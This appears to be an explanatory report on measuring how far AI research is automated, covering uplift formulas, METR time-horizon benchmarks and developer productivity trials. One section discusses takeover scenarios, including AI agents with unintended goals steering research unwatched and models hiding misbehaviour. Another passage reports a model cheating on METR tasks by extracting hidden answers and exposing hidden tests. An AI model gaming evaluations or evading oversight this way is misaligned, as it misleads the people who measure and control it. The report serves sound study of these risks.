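# Observable indicators of how far AI research and development has been automated

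## What "automated" means and what could be measured

Automating AI research means using AI systems to build further AI systems. "AI research" here covers all the work involved, including ideas, code, experiments, training runs and analysis, whether the aim is to make models safer or more capable. In 1964, I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (2026), an account by Toner, Beers and colleagues of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes the passage. OpenAI has now announced that it intends to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

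It is hard to say how much of AI research and development has already been automated. Companies and outsiders have offered test scores, counts of code, staff surveys, computing budgets and the speed at which new models improve as measures, and the answers can differ severalfold. Some of the difference is ordinary measurement error, but more of it probably comes from using "automated" for several different quantities.

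### The work itself

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI and categorized their daily work. Researchers start with a hypothesis, such as that a change to a model's architecture would help. They turn it into a plan and then into code, which may involve building a prototype, assembling a dataset and debugging. Running the experiment, sometimes across many machines, involves allocating computing power ("compute"), monitoring logs and dealing with faults. Researchers then analyze whether the results support the hypothesis and try to explain any odd model behavior. They also read other people's work and talk to colleagues.

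AI companies loosely divide this work between two jobs. Research scientists choose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running and make them cheaper. AI became established in engineering first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June 2026 the company's Claude models could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue.

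The extent of automation is the share of research tasks that AI carries out in practice, and how little human direction it receives. That share depends on how the tasks are weighted. Owen's interviewees spent relatively little time choosing research directions but thought the choice crucial to a project's success. An AI that codes, debugs and monitors has therefore done most of the work if tasks are weighted by hours, but may have done little of it if they are weighted by influence on the result.

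### Why it matters who does the work

In an AI takeover, AI systems end up holding power that people did not mean to give them and cannot take back. Many takeover scenarios involve automated research at an AI company, including *AI 2027*, in which the AI Futures Project dated the stages. This is partly because automated researchers could work around the clock, in as many copies as the available compute allows, so dangerous abilities might arrive before the defences against them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour.

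Automation can also reduce the number of people who understand the research. Researchers who no longer write or read the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it. If a company also needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people may decide what to build and release, with few checks on them. Toner and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they call more speculative, that AI agents with goals their makers did not intend could steer the research towards those goals while nobody is watching closely.

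Everyone else also has less time to react, and legislatures and regulators do not speed up to match. A company that uses its best model internally before releasing it can advance further than outsiders know. Toner and colleagues think a large acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act in the world.

None of this is inevitable. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave far more detailed logs than human researchers would tolerate, that AI tools can help with checking, and that researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on oversight. They concede that researchers could also spend it on building stronger models. Whether oversight improves or worsens depends a good deal on how fast the change comes, which has to be measured.

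### From ability to pace

A capable model can lead to faster AI progress through several steps, each of which can happen without the next. The model becomes able to do a research task, staff use it for that task, and their research output rises. Better algorithms, data and training methods then arrive sooner, and finally models improve faster.

Researchers may not use a model for a task even if it can do it. For example, a model may pass a debugging test but go unused because the real codebase is messier than the test or because, as some of Owen's interviewees expected, researchers need to know their own implementation closely. Running agents also takes compute that a team may prefer to use for something else.

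Using AI does not necessarily raise output. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites that result and adds that people with coding agents build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR this has included a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Such code adds to the amount written but does little for the research. Even useful code can be held up waiting for review, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

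A more productive researcher also does not necessarily produce more software progress, meaning gains in capability that come from better methods rather than larger training runs. Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes experiment compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be nothing worth running. Finally, software progress is only part of what makes models better. Companies also use more training compute, the computation that goes into the models they use or release, and finding algorithmic ideas faster does not by itself add training compute.

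Models may also improve faster for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of the four measures it examined, while the fourth showed no acceleration. The change came as companies were relying more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and letting models compute for longer before they answered. People could have developed these methods and achieved the faster improvement without help from AI.

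### Three quantities in one company

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI increases a researcher's total output, as if that person worked that many times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Progress acceleration is the factor by which models improve faster than in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause.

At a hypothetical company, researchers used to spend half their time coding. AI now does nine-tenths of the coding and none of their other work, so the extent of automation, measured in the old working hours, is 45%. Each researcher produces eight times as much code as before. Kwa analysed a similar eightfold rise at Anthropic, using a standard economic formula that treats coding and all other work as equally important inputs to research. Under this formula, if one input grows eightfold and the other stays constant, output grows by a factor of the square root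 of eight. Researcher uplift is therefore about 2.8, provided that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose.

To get from uplift to software progress takes another formula. Ryan Greenblatt proposed the one that several later analyses use, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model in April 2026:

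pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour and compute are both expressed as multiples of a starting level. Their exponents add up to one, so doubling both doubles the pace. "Labour" here means researcher uplift, or how fast researchers work, rather than headcount. Ten people do not do ten times the valuable work of one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a tenfold uplift as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

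If experiment compute stays fixed, the imaginary company's uplift of 2.8 makes its software progress 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress would be two-thirds of 1.8 plus one-third, or about 1.5, times as fast. A journalist could therefore accurately report that AI writes 90% of this company's code, that its researchers produce eight times as much code, or that its models are improving one and a half times as fast.

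The exponents are assumptions. Greenblatt says he is unsure of them and finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, or the reverse. The formula gives very different results under the two choices.

| Exponent on labour | Software pace at an uplift of 2.8 | Uplift needed to double software progress | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 10 | 21 |
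| 0.55 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The formula also assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce compute indefinitely, though at a worsening rate. If research instead needs the two in roughly fixed proportion, more labour adds almost nothing past some point. Greenblatt leans towards the first assumption, but only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

The formula describes the pace at one moment and leaves out how good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra, who gives labour and compute equal weight, estimates that AI would have to speed up labour four to nine times to double the pace of overall progress at first. Sustaining the doubled pace for several months would take a larger labour speedup, perhaps tenfold, because the problems would get harder faster while the human workforce kept growing at roughly its old rate.

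Careful estimates of the productivity uplift needed to double overall progress still differ widely. When Anthropic published a staff survey suggesting a fourfold productivity gain, it also estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which read literally means about fortyfold. Greenblatt's own estimate is around fivefold, and he puts the AI Futures Project's at around eightfold. A real fourfold uplift would therefore bring progress very close to a doubling by his estimate, but leave it far short of one by Anthropic's. He suspects that the survey did not measure uplift in this sense, which would remove some of the disagreement but also most of the survey's value.

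### Three branches

The scenarios fall roughly into three kinds. In assistance scenarios, AI speeds up human researchers, but progress accelerates only modestly. In bottleneck scenarios, AI does most research tasks, but compute or human judgement limits how much faster progress becomes. In self-sustaining scenarios, each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, without people having to add inputs faster.

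The last clause of that definition matters because a company can accelerate for years just by buying chips. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually with no help from AI. Self-sustaining progress requires AI's contribution to grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that such progress could yield dramatically better systems within months, even with a fixed stock of computing power. It acknowledges that fixed compute limits the number of experiments and that training each new generation can take months, but answers that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. The bottleneck and self-sustaining branches differ mainly on whether such savings would come fast enough.

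Human judgement could also be a bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less once the remaining parts set the pace. If people still choose what to work on, their speed limits the whole process. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs like the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems a fair description of much of the work. It suggests that a company may need human judgement less often, but that judgement could still be important.

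Actual progress may not fit either branch. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which progress is very rapid but people remain central because each advance creates new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. This scenario is too fast for the assistance branch and too dependent on people for the self-sustaining one.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Indicators of automation can change before automation itself does (leading) or after it (lagging). Tests of what models can do are leading indicators, because a model must be able to do a task before staff can rely on it. Figures on how a company uses AI change later, but they reflect real work, which tests do not. Hiring changes later still, and Toner and colleagues warn that in a fast transition AI could sideline employees before hiring and firing patterns changed. The pace of model improvement changes last, and an observer needs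 several models over several months to tell a new trend from one unusually good release.

Leading indicators precede automation by an uncertain amount of time, and sometimes the automation never follows. They are also scarcest where they would be most useful. There are many tests of coding, but evidence that AI can set a research direction may not appear until shortly before full automation. Chan and colleagues therefore propose a set of metrics to be read together. Many of the later signals are visible only from inside a company, and even an outsider given access may be unable to report them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

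The delays make it hard to tell a bottleneck from the start of a self-sustaining process when the distinction would be most useful. If AI's share of the research climbs steeply while the pace of improvement hardly moves, there may be a bottleneck, but the first months of a self-sustaining process could look the same while new methods wait for a training run to finish. Toner and colleagues found at their workshop that people expecting fast progress and people expecting slow progress could each explain away the other side's evidence in roughly this way, with the first group treating every obstacle as temporary and the second expecting another to follow.

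## Benchmarks of AI agents doing research engineering

Benchmarks are the usual way to find out whether a model can do research work. Most older ones are lists of questions with known answers, which test research engineering poorly because engineers spend much of their time running code, seeing what breaks and trying again. Evaluators therefore use agentic benchmarks, which give the model a task and a computer to do it on.

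The agent starts with written instructions, some files and often one or more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The agent also has a limit on time or on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. When it stops or reaches the limit, a script grades its work, for example by timing a program or measuring the accuracy of a trained model. A raw score is hard to interpret by itself, so evaluators usually pay human experts to attempt the same tasks under similar conditions for comparison.

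### Three early designs

METR's RE-Bench (Wijk et al., November 2024) has seven tasks, such as making a GPU program run faster or predicting good settings for a large training run from small experiments. The agent starts from a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0, while a strong solution by the task's author scores 1. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours each, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high. The agents tried out small changes very quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did. Claims that AI beats experts at such work therefore need to state how much time each side had.

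OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a dataset. The original human results serve as the baseline, and an agent earns a medal if its entry would have earned one in the original competition. The best agent at publication, which used OpenAI's o1-preview model, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

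PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to research. The agent reads one of 20 recent machine-learning papers and has to reproduce its results without the authors' code. A simple script can't grade this work, so the designers worked with the papers' authors to divide the 20 tasks into 8,316 small requirements, and another language model judges whether the agent has met each one. The best agent in the original tests scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts.

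In all three benchmarks, someone other than the agent chose a problem worth solving and decided how to judge success. Their successors mostly share this limitation. RE-Bench's tasks became part of a larger METR suite. In its system cards, the reports published alongside new models, OpenAI added an evaluation using 20 real problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day.

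### The time horizon

Benchmarks of research engineering report results in different units, such as Kaggle medals or the speed of a GPU program. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as a common scale. They timed people with relevant expertise on RE-Bench, on 66 short new tasks and on HCAST, a larger METR collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and then tested models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it would complete with 50% probability.

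Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can take this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h / t)^k, so the log odds fall linearly with log t.

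Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and k is 1. Its odds of success are 16 to 1 (94%) on a 15-minute task, 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task, and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. If k were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a good deal in how much a researcher could rely on them.

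A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would have helped only with the last group.

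The contractors METR times on these tasks have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they start each task with little context, as a new hire or freelancer would. An employee who knew the codebase would usually be faster, so an eight-hour horizon represents noticeably less than a day's work by an established researcher.

Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

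### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR revised its suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The first four rows below come from that revision, which METR made shortly before it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and published the result in May.

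| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

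Time horizons grew faster than some people who track them professionally had expected. In mid-January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already estimated at about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, though, because the suite had so few tasks long enough to test it.

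Suppose k is 1 in the formula and two models have horizons of 16 and 64 hours. On one-hour tasks they would succeed 94% and 98% of the time, so a few broken tasks or lucky runs could hide the fourfold difference between them. On 16-hour tasks they would succeed 50% and 80% of the time, and a modest number of attempts would be enough to distinguish them. METR's revised suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. The critical essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks of under four minutes, so those tasks are almost no help in measuring its limits. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

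With so few informative tasks, small scoring decisions can have large effects. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it added code to its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of the three figures robust. The 11.3-hour figure may be the most useful for someone deciding what to delegate, since a result obtained by cheating is no use to a researcher, but it could understate what the model would do if it could not cheat.

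The testing software can also affect results. When METR reran the same tasks on newer software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes were within the margins of error, although statistical tests suggested that o3 really had done slightly better on the older software.

The trend across models is more certain than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, including their failed attempts. Plausible errors could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The analysis could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would also distort the trend. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more than errors in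 the human times do. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and METR thinks this was largely because the new tasks had a somewhat different mix of difficulty.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update with much longer tasks that METR published on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months and tentatively predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to scale up reinforcement learning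 quickly. So far the slowdown has not appeared, and the doubling time has not clearly shortened either, as it might if AI were speeding up its own development enough to affect this measure.

### Would anyone merge the code?

SWE-bench Verified, for several years the best-known coding benchmark, gives an agent reported problems from open-source projects. The agent writes a change to the code and succeeds if the change passes the project's tests. Tests can check whether code works in the cases their writers thought of, but maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, also care whether the code is acceptable to keep in the project.

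METR (2026) had maintainers review such changes in a study published in March. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. The share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, according to daily.dev, a news aggregator for developers. Some changes were poorly written, some broke other parts of the project and some did not properly fix the original problem.

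Maintainers also disagree with one another and reject some human work. METR adjusted for this by having them review human-written changes too, and the finding held. But the agents had only one try, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the change, so METR does not regard the result as a basic limit on what the models can do. The models also date from between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the rejection rate for current models could be quite different. Test scores can probably still overstate the quality of an agent's work when nobody has time to send it back for revision.

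FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding-agent company Cognition released in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic reported in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. This grading is closer to what matters in a lab, where somebody has to maintain the code.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that some tests in coding benchmarks drawn from open-source projects check for one particular change and fail other correct solutions. Because the projects are public, models may also have seen the problems and their solutions during training. OpenAI gave both reasons in February 2026 when it concluded that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. METR keeps some of its tasks private and uses only providers that agree not to retain the data. This prevents models from memorising those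 tasks, but a company can still train its models on many similar ones and raise their scores more than their general ability.

### Saturated research evaluations

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer reveal differences between them or the limits of their abilities. Companies use research benchmarks partly to show that a new model falls below a danger threshold, and a saturated benchmark cannot show that. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research, so the tests no longer helped to rule out the level of autonomy that would call for stricter safeguards. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff instead. Two months later, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed two of three research tasks that would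 take an expert more than 40 hours.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in that family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines this threshold as having the same effect as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. METR agreed that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, because it could not base the judgement on its own attempt to measure the model's time horizon. The conclusion seems reasonable, but this reasoning would be least reliable when a threshold matters most, for a model that breaks the trend.

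### The parts that benchmarks miss

Few benchmarks test how well AI systems choose what to work on. In one experiment cited by Chan and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) had AI systems predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The systems outperformed human experts in some cases, but picking the better of two ideas is much easier than finding one worth testing.

The gap exists partly because tests are easiest to build when a computer can check the answer. Such tasks are also the easiest to train on, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. Benchmarks therefore probably overrepresent the skills that improve fastest.

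METR's November update tried to correct this with tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. They found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models are improving, however. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because an expert has to judge each answer.

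The benchmarks also leave out the size and messiness of real projects. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and it has found that agents do worse as tasks get messier. In a real project, the goal may change halfway through, the data may be wrong, and an early mistake may stay hidden for weeks. Even a perfect result on a task that takes a person one week is little evidence that an agent can handle these problems.

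### Success rates inside a lab

A high score shows that a model can do a kind of task once someone has specified it, prepared the files and written a way to check the result. In a lab, that preparation is part of the job, and a researcher who has to do it may save little time by delegating the rest.

OpenAI has published success rates for its agents on its own research work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that staff rarely used agents for high-level planning.

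In November OpenAI reported that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the rate varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). These figures are compatible with the September claim, because an agent can complete some tasks that take several days, especially with guidance, and still fail at many shorter ones on its own.

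If success falls steadily with length, a rate of 46% at two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two or three hours on OpenAI's real work. METR's November figure of about a working week is more than ten times that. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates an even larger gap at 80% success, where horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. METR did not measure the projected horizons directly. They come from a conversion that uses the capabilities index, a single score fitted from many benchmarks, which may explain some of Naam's gap.

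Much of the remaining gap could come from how each side counts human time. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take METR's contractors a day or more, because they would have to learn the codebase first, and METR would then count it as a much longer task. Employees may also judge the work more strictly than a scoring script does. The benchmark could still be valid under either explanation, but a one-week horizon would not show that a lab can delegate a week of its own work.

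Differences in context and strictness should affect the trend less, as long as they stay roughly constant. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projections from METR's data would imply. A discrepancy in the trend would be the more serious problem for anyone who uses benchmarks as an early warning, although four months at one company is a short record.

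## Controlled experiments on how much AI speeds people up

Most benchmarks test an AI system working alone, but researchers mostly work with AI. The time they save depends on how long they spend writing prompts, waiting for answers and fixing the results. Comparing work people chose to do with AI to work done without it is a poor way to measure this saving, because keen users may already be faster programmers and developers tend to use AI for the tasks that suit it.

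A randomized controlled trial avoids both problems. For each person or each task, a coin flip decides whether the participant may use AI. Over many flips, fast workers and easy tasks end up split about evenly between the AI and no-AI groups, so any difference in speed must come from AI or luck, and statistical methods can estimate how large a difference luck alone could produce. The result applies only to the people, tasks and tools in that trial, whereas researcher uplift covers all of a researcher's work.

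### METR's early-2025 trial

Most earlier studies found that AI made programmers more productive. One trial found a 56% speedup, but the task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably resembles a lot of the code that models train on. Studies of ordinary work found gains of 14% to 51%, but they measured output by things like lines of code, which AI can increase without more work getting done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's attempt to avoid both weaknesses by using real tasks that the developers defined before they knew whether they could use AI.

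METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. The projects have strict reviewers, so developers could not save much time by submitting worse work.

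The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), so the developers worked about 0.84 times as fast with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% figure corrects for the AI-allowed tasks being slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could judge tasks in general but misjudged what AI contributed. Each developer did a task only once, with or without AI, and so had no direct comparison to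 learn from. Some also found that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

The general public seems to have a similar bias. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 1,000 US adults were randomly assigned to do tasks alone or with a chatbot while a hidden timer ran. On simple tasks, people expected AI to help more than it did. Surveys of how much faster AI makes people may therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

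### Why AI slowed the developers down

The developers recorded their screens, and METR labelled 143 hours of these recordings by activity. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and, to a lesser extent, doing nothing visible.

METR considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which probably led them to use it where it did not help. They already knew the code well, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The models lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors share, such as which parts of the code are delicate.

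The evidence went against six other explanations, including out-of-date models and unfamiliar editing software. Only 44% of the developers had used the editor, Cursor, before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount. The evidence was unclear on the remaining ten explanations. METR treats this analysis as speculative because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many subgroups.

Sixteen people are also a small sample, and developers who relied heavily on AI may have been less likely to join. METR thinks the same tools could have sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. AI research probably includes both that kind of work and the kind METR tested. Engineers at an AI company know their main codebase closely, as these developers did, but researchers also write many short programs for a single experiment. The models tested are now far out of date, so the slowdown is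 weak evidence about AI research in late 2026. The perception gap is harder to dismiss, because better models do not obviously make people better at estimating how long they would have taken without AI.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial.

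| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| 10 of the same, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

Both of the later intervals are consistent with AI having no effect. But METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates, because the developers who expected the most from AI were avoiding the trial, with more of them than before refusing to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

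Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 18. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the trial, the trial would show no effect.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip had forbidden AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The tasks completed with and without AI were therefore no longer quite comparable, though METR judged this problem less severe. Agents also made hours harder to record, because a developer might work on something unrelated while an agent ran. METR (2026) had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

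An outside reanalysis gives some support to METR's view of the bias. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%. If expected gains predict real ones, the tasks that developers withheld from the experiment would have raised the average speedup. The reanalysis can't estimate by how much, because nobody timed those tasks.

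METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", while the original announcement called the data only very weak evidence of its size. These statements are compatible, but the trial is much better evidence that AI speeds developers up than of how much it does. The refusals are also some evidence, since developers who turn down paid work to keep using AI clearly value it, though after the early-2025 result it would be rash to assume that they value it only for speed.

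METR considered assigning each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or on none. This would prevent developers from withholding particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR also considered shorter, better-paid experiments and giving every participant the same task.

### Trials on research tasks

METR has since piloted the same-task design on machine-learning work. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose.) METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

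This design avoids much of what went wrong in the follow-up, because nobody can hold back a task and nobody has to work without AI. But the 1.8 is the speedup from Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6. The pilot had no group without AI, so the total speedup over working by hand is still unknown. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. The task also has the limitations of a benchmark, since METR chose the problem and the answer can be scored with a timer. The design may be most useful when repeated, since a series of trials that each compare a new model with the previous one could show whether the gains are growing.

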